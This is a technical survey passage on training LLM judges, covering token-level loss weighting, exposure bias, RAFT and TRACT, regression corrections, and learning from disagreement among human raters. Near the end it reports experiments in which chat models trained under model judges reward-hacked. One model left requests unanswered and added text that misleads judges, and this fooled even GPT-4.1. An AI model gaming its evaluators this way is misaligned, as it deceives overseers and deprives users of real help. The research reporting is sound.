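The reference explanation for the gift-wrapping summary contains the sentence "It leaves out the price of the gift wrapping". Suppose that after "It" the judge gives "omits" a probability of 0.6 and "leaves" a probability of 0.1. Both words could start a correct criticism, but only the probability of "leaves" enters the loss, which is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for this token. Raising that probability to 0.5 would lower the sum by 1.61, twice as much as the entire improvement in the rating. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it would also push "omits" down to 0.5 or less, making that correct wording less likely.

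The loss also doesn't reflect how serious a difference from the reference is. If the judge gives the reference token the same probability in two places, the loss is the same at both, even if the likely alternative is a wrong price in one and a synonym in the other.

More varied references reduce this problem. If half the explanations for similar summaries use "omits" and half use "leaves out", the judge does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and it can't go lower on new chats because nothing in them predicts which wording the reference will use. In general, the expected loss on a token is the entropy of the reference wording (how unpredictable it is) plus a term for how far the judge's probabilities are from the true ones. On new chats, training can reduce only the second term, but on training records the judge can also get below the entropy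 by memorising which wording goes with which chat.

Hong and colleagues found some evidence that committing to one wording is harmful. Accuracy on out-of-distribution data improved when they left out the positions where their training signal concentrated most strongly, often on a single name for a criterion, and kept those where it spread across several suitable names.

Citations suit this kind of loss better because a quotation should match the transcript exactly. After the first few tokens of "We offer gift wrapping but it cost $4.99 per item", the judge can predict the rest by copying. Most of the loss should therefore fall on the first tokens, where the judge chooses the passage. A different passage that supports the criticism equally well would still count as an error.

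### Reference text in training, the judge's own text in use

During fine-tuning, the judge predicts each token from the reference text that precedes it. Even if it would have written "omits" where the reference has "leaves", its next prediction is based on "leaves". In use, there is no reference text, so the judge continues from what it has already written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

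A small chance per token of departing from text like the references adds up over a long output. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of taking the judge into text unlike its references. The chance that it reaches the rating, after 178 tokens of explanation and citation, without such a departure is 0.99¹⁷⁸, or about 17%. This is a simplification, since most departures are harmless paraphrases. The harmful ones are mistakes that affect what follows, such as falsely stating that the summary gives all the details of the agent's answer. The judge's training records contain few examples of how to recover from such a mistake, because reference explanations rarely contain a false claim followed by a correction.

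The order of the parts determines where this mismatch matters. If the explanation comes first, the judge has learned to rate after reference explanations, but in use it rates after its own. If the rating comes first, the rating has no mismatch, because only the inputs precede it. The explanation, however, may have to follow a wrong rating, which the training record for that summary never contained.

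Training on the judge's own outputs addresses the mismatch. *From Generation to Judgment* describes InstructScore, a judge that writes diagnostic reports and was trained further on reports it had generated. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a judge to read the record of a coding agent's work and decide whether the agent solved the task. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning from GPT-5.5, then used reinforcement learning, in which the judge wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded when its verdict matched the results of software tests. Accuracy was 57% for the base model, 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning.

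About 66% of the attempts in the test set were successful, so a judge that approved everything would have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned one. But the fine-tuned judge caught 62% of the failed attempts, whereas the base model caught almost none. Reinforcement learning raised that figure only to 64%, and most of its gain came from approving 85% of the successful attempts instead of 67%. Practice on the judge's own text may explain some of this improvement, but reinforcement learning also used about ten times as many records as fine-tuning and rewarded the verdict directly. The fine-tuning data also didn't match the judge's task, because GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning after comparing a successful attempt with a failed one, while the judge sees only one attempt at a time.

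### Separate weights for the parts

A developer who thinks the rating counts for too little can average the loss within each part and then choose the weights. For the gift-wrapping record, leaving out the end marker, this gives

L′ = α · E/150 + β · C/28 + γ · R

With all three weights set to 1, the better explanation lowers the loss by 0.2 and the better rating lowers it by 0.81. The better rating now counts about four times as much as the better explanation, whereas before it counted 1/37 as much.

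ARBITER is the closest test of this idea, since its output contains reasoning, a label and phrases quoted from the prompt as evidence. In the loss, Islam and colleagues gave the label and the evidence phrases a weight of 1, an intermediate token that names the winning argument 0.5, and the reasoning and formatting 0.1. They compared this loss with plain fine-tuning by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe prompts or phrases the judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Three training sets, three test sets and two tasks (labelling the prompt and finding the evidence) made 18 comparisons for each kind of reasoning. The weighted loss gave a higher F1 in 17 of the 18 with ARBITER's two-sided reasoning, and also in 17 of the 18 with simpler reasoning.

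Plain fine-tuning on the simpler reasoning did worse than plain fine-tuning without reasoning in all 18 comparisons. This is consistent with the reasoning tokens outweighing the label in the loss, but poor reasoning in the targets could also explain it.

The weighted loss also includes an extra term that pulls the model's internal representation of its reasoning towards the correct side, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. The paper's results suggest that they account for most of it. Without the extra term, ARBITER still beat plain fine-tuning on the same reasoning in 14 of the 18 comparisons.

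The exact weights mattered little. Islam and colleagues started with every weight at 1 and changed one at a time, going as low as 0.05. Label F1 stayed between 87.0 and 88.7, and their chosen weights scored 87.9, compared with 88.1 for equal weights. Even a label weight of 0.05 did no harm, but the token that names the winning argument also reveals the label, so the correct verdict still had a large weight elsewhere in the target. The main benefit appears to come from averaging the loss within each part, which stops long parts from dominating.

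Another option is to train on the whole target first and then only on its short final part. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on maths and general questions, not on judges. In the second stage, the model still read the reference reasoning, but only the answer tokens entered the loss. Compared with the first stage alone, a combined score for accuracy and format rose by between 0.8 and 4.8 points on five models, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. Training only on the answers from the start often damaged the format. On one set of maths problems, one model's share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. A judge trained in two stages would still learn to give its rating after reference explanations, but in use it would give its rating after its own.

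Other methods set weights automatically, but some could work badly for a judge. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) gives more weight to whichever part has the larger total loss. That helps when the other part is boilerplate, but in a judge's target it would usually favor the long explanation, whose loss comes partly from harmless differences in wording. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) uses as a comparison, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. "Leaves", at 0.1, would count for a tenth as much, which softens the penalty for a paraphrase. But the same would happen to a correct rating at 0.1, so the ratings the judge gets most wrong would have the least influence.

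*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) combined Dynamic Fine-Tuning with separate weights for groups of tokens on a question-answering task, and measured AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.790 on the kind of material used in training, which could be noise. On held-out material it fell from 0.604 to 0.542, and it dropped in all three runs. The paper recommends equal weights for the tokens within each part.

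## Fitting the rating as a number

Cross-entropy treats the five scores as unrelated categories, so giving the rating token more weight doesn't teach the judge that a 3 is closer to a 4 than a 1 is.

### What cross-entropy misses

Suppose the reference rating is 4 and two judges assign the scores these probabilities:

| | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Cross-entropy loss | Expected rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
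| Judge A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.9 | 1.21 |

Both judges have a loss of −ln 0.5, because the loss depends only on the probability of the 4. The expected rating, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities, differs clearly between the two judges because Judge A puts the rest of its probability on neighbouring scores, while Judge B has a 40% chance of giving the lowest score.

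Judges usually output either the most likely score or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The most likely score is 4 for both judges, which hides the difference. With random draws, the average squared error is 0.5 for Judge A and 3.7 for Judge B. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, proposed reporting the expected rating instead:

ŷ = Σₖ k · p(k | x)

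Computing the expected rating needs no training, only access to the judge's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, it has the lowest expected squared error of any single number. Otherwise it can be less accurate than the most likely score, as with Judge B, whose expected rating of 2.9 is further from the reference.

### Training the expected rating

The next step is to use the expected rating in the loss. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) replaces cross-entropy on the score with (ŷ − y*)², where ŷ is the expected rating and y* is the reference rating. The paper calls this method RAFT.

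Cross-entropy raises Judge B's raw score for 4 and lowers its scores for 1 and 5, since both are wrong. Squared error raises the scores for both 4 and 5 and lowers the score for 1, because making a 5 more likely helps raise the average from 2.9. This loss changes the raw score for rating k in proportion to (y* − ŷ) · pₖ · (k − ŷ), so it starts to lower the score for 5 once the average passes 4.

Squared error also has a weakness, because it depends only on the expected rating. If the reference rating is 4, a judge that gives a 1 with probability 0.25 and a 5 with probability 0.75 has an expected rating of 4 and so no loss, though it never outputs a 4. The methods below that train the judge itself fix this by adding some cross-entropy on the score.

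Squared error also suits the usual measure of success, Pearson correlation. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that predicting the average reference rating, given everything the judge has read, both minimises squared error and maximises Pearson correlation.

### TRACT's two stages

RAFT trains a judge to output a score without an explanation. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended it to judges that write an explanation first, with the loss

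L = λ(ŷ − y*)² − ln p(e, y* | x)

Here e is the explanation, and the judge computes ŷ after reading it. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy over the explanation and the rating, so the rating token counts in both terms.

In the first stage, Chiang and colleagues train a base model on the Feedback Collection, the 100,000 GPT-4 records used to train Prometheus. The resulting judge then writes a new explanation and score for every training record. They keep the new explanation but replace the new score with the original reference rating. In the second stage, they train a fresh copy of the base model on these records with the same loss.

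The second stage is meant to reduce exposure bias, the mismatch between the text the judge is trained on and the text it generates. Chiang and colleagues found that, on the training records, the first-stage judge's ratings had a root mean squared error of 0.12 when it was given GPT-4's explanations and 0.63 when it was given its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either set of explanations.

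They attribute the first gap to differences between the two kinds of text. Another likely cause is that GPT-4's explanations reveal the score, whereas the first-stage judge had to work from the response. The first-stage judge's explanations are sometimes wrong, and the second stage can train the new judge in how far to rely on such text. The drawback is that some training records now pair an explanation with a rating it doesn't support. This seems to do little harm, since GPT-4 graded 200 records of each kind and gave the self-written explanations an average of 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for its own.

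### How much TRACT gains, and from what

The base models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of the four test sets, Feedback Bench, has 1,000 responses generated the same way as the training data. The other three, Flask (2,000 responses), Vicuna Bench (320) and a version of MT-Bench with scores (320), contain responses from ordinary chat models. Their reference scores are averages of several ratings by people or GPT-4, so a high correlation partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. The table gives the Pearson correlation averaged over the four sets.

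| Training | Output | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, cross-entropy | One score | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Explanation and score, cross-entropy | One score | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| Score only, squared error (RAFT) | Expected rating | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| TRACT | Expected rating | 0.650 | 0.675 |

Prometheus 2, which started from the same Mistral model and used additional training data, reached 0.591. RAFT scored higher without generating explanations. With Llama, TRACT's lead over RAFT came entirely from Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, the two smallest sets, and the two methods were level on the others. TRACT took about 100 hours to train on one GPU, twice as long as a single stage.

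Chiang and colleagues then changed one or two parts of TRACT at a time on Mistral:

| Version | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Full TRACT | 0.650 |
| GPT-4's explanations only, no second stage | 0.556 |
| Self-written explanations, cross-entropy only, expected rating | 0.617 |
| Self-written explanations, cross-entropy only, one score | 0.521 |
| Second stage continues from the first-stage judge | 0.515 |

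Without the self-written explanations, squared error did not help, reaching 0.556 against 0.557 for plain cross-entropy on the same GPT-4 text. This makes sense if GPT-4's explanations already reveal the score, because squared error then has little left to correct.

The third and fourth versions separate the effect of the loss from the effect of how the judge outputs its rating. Switching from one score to the expected rating raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617, and training with squared error added another 0.033. About three-quarters of the gain came without changing the loss. Some of that improvement came from reduced noise, since the single score was a random draw. The plain judge also improved when Chiang and colleagues averaged its scores over several explanations, but it still did worse than TRACT with one explanation.

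They also tried training with cross-entropy first and squared error alone afterwards, but the explanations became much worse. One contained "(Score 5)" halfway through and ended with a 4, and others left out the closing phrase that marks where the rating begins.

The second stage may matter less for newer models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, the one-stage version with GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.619 and TRACT averaged 0.631. All the gain came from Feedback Bench. On the three outside sets, the average correlation fell from 0.544 to 0.526, while on Mistral it had risen from 0.448 to 0.530.

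REAL, the paper's own method, keeps the squared error but replaces the fixed explanations with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several explanations for each response. Training makes an explanation more likely if the expected rating that follows it is closer to the reference than usual, and also corrects the rating directly. The average correlation was 0.679 on Mistral, 0.670 on Qwen3-8B and 0.710 on Qwen3-32B, where the fine-tuned judge that REAL started from reached 0.626. REAL did slightly worse than TRACT on Feedback Bench, so all of its improvement over TRACT came from the outside sets.

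Extra training alone doesn't explain this. Reinforcement learning from the same starting points, with a reward only for the exact score, reached 0.641 on Mistral and 0.632 on Qwen3-8B. A reward based on the distance between the most likely score and the reference did no better, at 0.634 on Mistral. Many explanations lead to the same most likely score and so earn the same reward, even when their expected ratings differ, such as 4.99 and 4.70.

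### A regression on top of an unchanged judge

A developer with a few hundred human scores may not want to retrain a judge at all. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge as it is and correct its score afterwards. The judge writes its explanation e and score b as usual. The explanation then becomes a vector φ(e) of 4,096 numbers, taken from the judge's last layer, and a linear regression predicts the human score:

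f = θ · φ(e) + w · b + c

Fitting θ, w and c by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, takes seconds. If θ and c are 0 and w is 1, the formula returns the judge's own score, so with enough data the regression should do at least as well as the judge. A second version treats the scores as categories and predicts the most likely one.

Sahoo and colleagues compared both with fine-tuning the same judge on the same human scores by cross-entropy. They used only a tenth of each training set: 859 summaries rated from 1 to 7, and about 2,030 assistant responses rated on a five-point scale. These are the results with Prometheus 2 as the judge:

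| | Summaries: squared error | Exact match | Correlation | Responses: squared error | Exact match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 6.35 | 16.8% | 0.317 | 2.23 | 35.5% | 0.197 |
| Least squares | 2.63 | 19.5% | 0.323 | 1.43 | 29.1% | 0.295 |
| Categories | 3.24 | 22.9% | 0.318 | 1.66 | 41.6% | 0.171 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.62 | 27.5% | 0.370 | 2.13 | 43.7% | 0.336 |

Least squares has by far the lowest squared error, but giving every summary the average human score would do nearly as well on the summaries. The counts in the paper's confusion matrices imply that the human scores for the summaries have a variance of about 2.87, which would be the squared error of this constant prediction and is much lower than Prometheus 2's. Sahoo and colleagues note that the least-squares predictions cluster around the mean. On the summaries, the regression mostly learned how generous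 the human raters were, and its correlation with their scores hardly rose. On the assistant responses, it also got better at telling good responses from bad ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correlation rose on the responses but fell on the summaries, from 0.277 to 0.225.

The better method depends on the amount of data and the goal. Least squares had a lower squared error than fine-tuning at every training size from 86 summaries up, except the full set of 8,590. Fine-tuning always gave more exact matches with Prometheus 2, but with Llama the category version gave more until the developers had more than a fifth of the data.

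Pairs show a similar pattern. The judge assesses each response in a pair separately, and the regression uses the difference between the two explanations' vectors. With Llama and 680 training pairs built around fluent but flawed responses, the regression picked the right response 80.0% of the time and fine-tuning 72.3%. With 8,390 pairs ranked by GPT-4, fine-tuning was right 77.0% of the time and the regression 63.5%. The regression has about 4,000 weights, so it can learn from little data, but it can't improve an explanation that overlooks what matters.

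The regression also took less compute, using 0.8 GPU minutes on the summaries against 14.2 for fine-tuning. That leaves out the time the judge needs to write the 859 explanations, about two minutes at the speed the paper reports. With that time included, the regression is roughly five times as fast as fine-tuning, rather than eighteen. Sahoo and colleagues didn't compare their method with RAFT or TRACT, which would be a harder test than cross-entropy.

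One drawback is that the regression changes the score but not the explanation. If the judge gives the gift-wrapping summary a 5 and praises its accuracy, the regression may lower the rating to 3.4, but the reader still sees the explanation written for a 5.

### When the raters disagree

All of these methods fit one number per record, even when several people have rated the same response. Suppose three people give the gift-wrapping summary a 3 because the price is missing, and two give it a 5 because the customer only asked whether gift wrapping was possible. The majority rating is 3 and the mean is 3.8. Four 4s and a 3 also have a mean of 3.8, although those raters nearly agree.

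The best rating to predict depends on the measure used to score the evaluator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the ideal judge predicts the majority vote under accuracy and the mean under root mean squared error. Neither the majority vote nor the mean shows whether the raters split into two camps.

Such splits are common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A prompted judge's agreement with the winning rating was 0.34 when two of the five people had chosen it and 0.38 when three or four had. That rise is small, though the paper calls the judge's performance heavily correlated with human agreement. Agreement among the people themselves rose more, from 0.47 to 0.69.

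*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested whether the probabilities that prompted judges assign to each score reflect disagreement among human raters. The spread of the judges' scores correlated at most weakly with the spread of the human ratings, and not at all for qualities such as verbosity. Developers who want the probabilities to reflect disagreement will probably have to train judges to do this.

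One way is to use the whole distribution of ratings as the target. For the gift-wrapping summary, that is 0.6 on the 3 and 0.4 on the 5. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution p to the judge's distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence between the raters' distribution and the judge's is 0 when the two are identical. If three in five raters give a 3 and two in five give a 5, a judge that puts 0.95 on the 3 and 0.03 on the 5 has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.05 against the majority rating. Its KL divergence is 0.76, because it puts almost no probability on a rating that two in five raters gave. A judge that matches the raters exactly has a higher majority-rating loss, 0.51. Training on the majority rating therefore pushes the judge to put too little probability on the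 minority rating.

Chen and colleagues added a little cross-entropy on the majority rating for stability. They also allowed for the fact that a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of what people think. Before each update they shifted the human distribution slightly, in whichever direction raised the loss most, and trained on the shifted version. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on SummEval, a set of news summaries rated from 1 to 5, and on the human preferences in MT-Bench:

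| Target | SummEval: KL divergence | Accuracy | MT-Bench: KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Most frequent rating | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Full distribution | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.68 | 63.6% |

The judge's probabilities move closer to the human ones, while its most likely verdict is right about as often as before. On MT-Bench, the distribution itself contributed almost nothing, since training on it without the shifts gave a KL divergence of 0.831, compared with 0.833 for training on the most frequent rating. Some MT-Bench pairs have only one reviewer, so their "distribution" is a single verdict. The shifts may have helped mainly by making the judge less certain.

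Work on other classifiers also suggests that the benefit is in the probabilities. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that training on the full distribution reduced models' KL divergence from the annotators by 32% on average, with accuracy as good or better on all three datasets.

Developers don't need a special loss for this. The average cross-entropy over the five individual ratings differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so a judge can train on one rater's score at a time and learn the same distribution. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) confirmed that the two approaches reach the same result when many annotations are available. Both had a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.019, against 0.082 for training on the majority vote. With few annotators per item, training on individual labels worked better in all 12 comparisons.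 This is useful for judges because most datasets have few ratings per response. Merging the ratings before training, as in most of the datasets described earlier, can therefore discard information that ordinary fine-tuning could have used.

KL divergence, like cross-entropy, still ignores the distance between scores. A judge that moves the minority's 0.4 from the 5 to the 1 gets the same penalty as one that moves it to the 4. Squared error accounts for distance, but only through the mean. The mean is probably enough for ranking summaries, but a developer who wants to send disputed summaries to a person needs the distribution.

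Explanations are harder to fit into this scheme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge explains only one sampled verdict, not the rest of the distribution. For the gift-wrapping summary, it might output 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 5, then write only about the missing price. The reader would not learn why two people in five might give the summary a 5.

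## Whether explanation targets improve the rating

Developers train judges on explanations for three reasons: an explanation carries more information than a rating, it lets the judge reason before it rates, and it lets a person check the verdict. Only the first two are reasons to expect more accurate ratings. A fuller explanation would help the person checking the verdict without necessarily making the rating more accurate.

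### What each claim predicts

A choice among five scores carries at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information. A judge given only a 3 for the gift-wrapping summary has to infer from many other records what the summary did wrong, but the fault is stated in the explanation "It leaves out the price of the gift wrapping". If explanations help because of this extra information, a judge trained on them should rate better even when it outputs only a score.

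The claim about reasoning is that writing an explanation first helps the judge in use, because it can work through the comparison with the transcript before giving a score. If so, the benefit should disappear when the judge skips the explanation.

Explanations let people check the judge's ratings, even if they don't make those ratings any better. For example, a manager who reads that the price is missing can look at the chat and overrule the judge. Some developers will want explanations for this reason alone, and for them the main question is whether explanations do any harm.

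Most experiments train the judge to write explanations and also have it write them at test time. They can show whether the information in the training explanations and the reasoning at test time help together, but they can't separate the two effects.

### Comparisons that keep the ratings fixed

In 2023 Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus with and without GPT-4's feedback in the targets. The table gives the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores:

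| Test set | Feedback and score | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, with rubrics from the training data | 0.860 | 0.668 |
| Their own, with new rubrics | 0.847 | 0.673 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.457 | 0.413 |

Training on feedback raised the judge's correlation about four times as much on the paper's own test set as on Vicuna Bench, where the gain of 0.04 on 320 responses could be noise. This is probably because GPT-4 wrote the training responses to fit preset scores, so the judge learned from the feedback to recognize deliberate faults. That skill is probably less useful for Vicuna Bench, where the answers come from ordinary chat models. The judge's inputs mattered more than feedback there, since leaving out the rubric lowered the correlation by 0.10 and leaving out the reference answer lowered it by 0.11.

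The thinking traces that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed from human ratings allow a comparison against people instead of GPT-4. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that already wrote out its reasoning before it answered. They trained it on eight rating tasks from five datasets and measured Kendall's tau with the human ratings:

| Task | Before training | Ratings only | Traces and ratings |
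|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a short story | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| How engaging a short story is | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Quality of a student essay | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Consistency of a news summary | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.276 |
| Fluency of a news summary | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Quality of a translation | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Correctness of a chatbot's response | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
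| Helpfulness of a chatbot's response | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Training on traces gave better results than training on ratings alone on seven of the eight tasks. It also raised the average from 0.151 to 0.216 for a Llama model of the same size, which had likewise learned to reason. These gains are useful for small models, but four large prompted models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, averaged 0.316 on the same tasks without any training.

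The judges in the table's comparison with ratings alone differed in more than whether they were trained on explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate judge for each task on the traces, but a single judge on the ratings from all the tasks. More importantly, the base model reasoned by default, and training on bare ratings taught it to stop. The ratings-only judge therefore had neither the reference explanations nor its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the missing reasoning at test time, which supports the claim about reasoning more than the claim about information.

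The exception is engagement, where the judge trained on traces ranked the stories almost at random. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task had too few good records. The judge's mean squared error still fell from 1.94 to 1.36, so its scores moved closer to the human ones even though its ranking got worse. For the consistency of news summaries, the ranking improved but the squared error rose from 2.90 to 3.48, and with the Llama model it rose from 1.78 to 4.02. A developer who needs the scores themselves, for example to reject every summary below a 3, could have ended up with a worse judge.

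*CARE* (2026) avoids the problem of suppressing a model's usual reasoning, because its base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, don't reason at length by default. They were trained to rate the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between a therapist and a client, with explanations written by experts. With Llama, adding explanations to the ratings raised the correlation by about 16% for agreement on goals and 11% for agreement on tasks. For the personal bond, the mean squared error fell from 0.92 to 0.70. The pattern was similar with Qwen. This is some of the better evidence that explanations help, though it comes from one narrow kind of rating.

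### When explanations lower accuracy

Other fine-tuning results are less favourable. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once to output only the answer and once to write a rationale first. The tasks included maths, common-sense questions and several kinds of text classification, but not judging. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

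Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly classification tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. They raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four maths datasets and also helped on two sets of science questions. The pattern held across different base models, learning rates and prompts, and when stronger models wrote the rationales.

The content of the rationales caused the harm. When the researchers replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone. The extra tokens therefore didn't cause the losses, but they also gave the model no obvious advantage. If the same holds for judges, adding text before the rating won't help unless it contains useful intermediate steps.

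The researchers also examined 100 cases in which the model with rationales was wrong and the one without was right. In 57 the rationale was illogical, in 18 it was sensible but missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, so the model usually followed its bad reasoning. For example, a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference belonged under science and technology, but the rationale discussed the company's decisions and led to "business". A judge can go wrong in the same way if its explanation starts with the birthday missing from the gift-wrapping summary and never discusses the price.

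Explanations helped calibration more. Zhu and colleagues had each model answer ten times and took the share of votes for the winning answer as its confidence. On 12 of the 18 tasks, this confidence was closer to the model's accuracy when the model wrote rationales. On the five tasks with the largest improvement, the average calibration error was about 0.12 before training, 0.506 after training on answers alone, and 0.059 after training with rationales. Training on answers alone had therefore made the model far too confident.

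Across the tasks, the change in calibration closely followed the change in accuracy:

improvement in calibration error = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.05

By this formula, rationales improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because an overconfident model's calibration error is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy, so any gain in accuracy reduces the error if confidence stays the same. Even so, a judge that reasons may be useful when a developer wants to send uncertain verdicts to a person, although measuring confidence with ten full explanations per verdict would take a lot of compute.

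### Training on the teacher's reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons for judges. Its "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that shows its reasoning. This judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 records. Some learned to output only the score. Others learned to write the gold-standard judge's reasoning before the score, and then went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference. The reinforcement learning mainly corrected formatting errors, which had affected 5–10% of outputs.

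They measured agreement with the gold-standard judge by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement on their scale and 0 for agreement at chance level. The table combines their results for several trained judges:

| Judge | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | Score only | 87.8 |
| 14B | Score only, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge as input | 89.7 |
| 4B | Reasons first, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 |
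| 4B | Reference reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 |
| 8B | Reasons first, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 |
| 8B | Reference reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 |

On these scores, reasoning helped only a little. The 8B reasoning judge scored slightly higher than a score-only judge nearly twice its size, and slightly lower than that larger judge with rubrics. Training of any kind mattered much more, since the 14B model's agreement was only 41.7 before training. The gap between judges that reason and those that don't was clearly larger before training than after.

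Reasoning still helped when the judges chose between two responses instead. The trained 8B judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of pairs when it reasoned and 90.0% when it didn't, so reasoning removed nearly half of the errors. Before training, the figures were 85.0% and 79.8%, almost the same gap in percentage points.

Judges trained on longer reference reasoning also scored higher. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at lower effort and kept only the records on which it still gave the same verdict. An 8B judge scored 79.9 when trained on the shortest reasoning, which averaged about 43 tokens, 86.0 with about 200 tokens, and 89.3 with the usual 980 or so. The shortest reasoning came with fewer training records, 125,000 instead of 164,000, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of more than nine points. The score-only 14B judge did eight points better than the 8B judge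 trained on the shortest reasoning, so a couple of sentences of explanation may be worse than none, although some of that gap could be due to the difference in model size.

### Models trained under these judges

Small differences in agreement poorly predicted what happens when another model learns from the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues trained three chat models by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, and had the gold-standard judge score their answers throughout training.

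Every chat model trained with a score-only judge ended in severe reward hacking, where the judge's scores kept rising while the model's answers got worse by the gold standard. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics didn't prevent it either, though the 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table.

Models trained under the 4B and 8B judges that had learned from the reference reasoning kept improving on the gold-standard scores. Judges that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone failed much as the score-only judges had. The 4B version's agreement was only 0.8 points lower than that of the 4B judge trained on reference reasoning, so the ordinary test showed almost no sign of the problem. Short reference reasoning led to more reward hacking than medium-length reasoning, which produced weaker chat models than the full reasoning. A 1.7B reasoning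 judge did better than a 1.7B score-only judge, but the models trained under it still got worse in the end.

This is not strong evidence for explanation targets, because at least the most successful model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, did not produce good answers. It had learned to leave requests unanswered and add text that misleads model judges, and it did so in all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding these outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where the model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

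Reference reasoning plausibly made the small judges more faithful copies of gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. Whatever fooled them would then also fool gpt-oss-120b, whereas a score-only judge would have weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share. If so, explanation targets did improve the ratings by the measure Liu and colleagues used, closeness to the teacher. The experiment included no human ratings, so it can't show whether explanation targets also brought the ratings closer to human opinion.

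### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Rationales help with maths because the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down. Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped more on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how often a model trained on answers alone was wrong. If the slope of their fitted line is read as their argument implies, rationales stopped helping when that model's accuracy reached about 84%, and they tended to do harm above that.

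Under that rule, developers would train judges on explanations for almost every rating task, because few judges match human ratings on a five-point scale close to 84% of the time. The rule is easy to apply, since a score-only judge costs little to train and a developer can measure its accuracy first. But low accuracy on ratings often means that the raters disagree, and reasoning cannot predict which of two defensible scores a particular rater chose.

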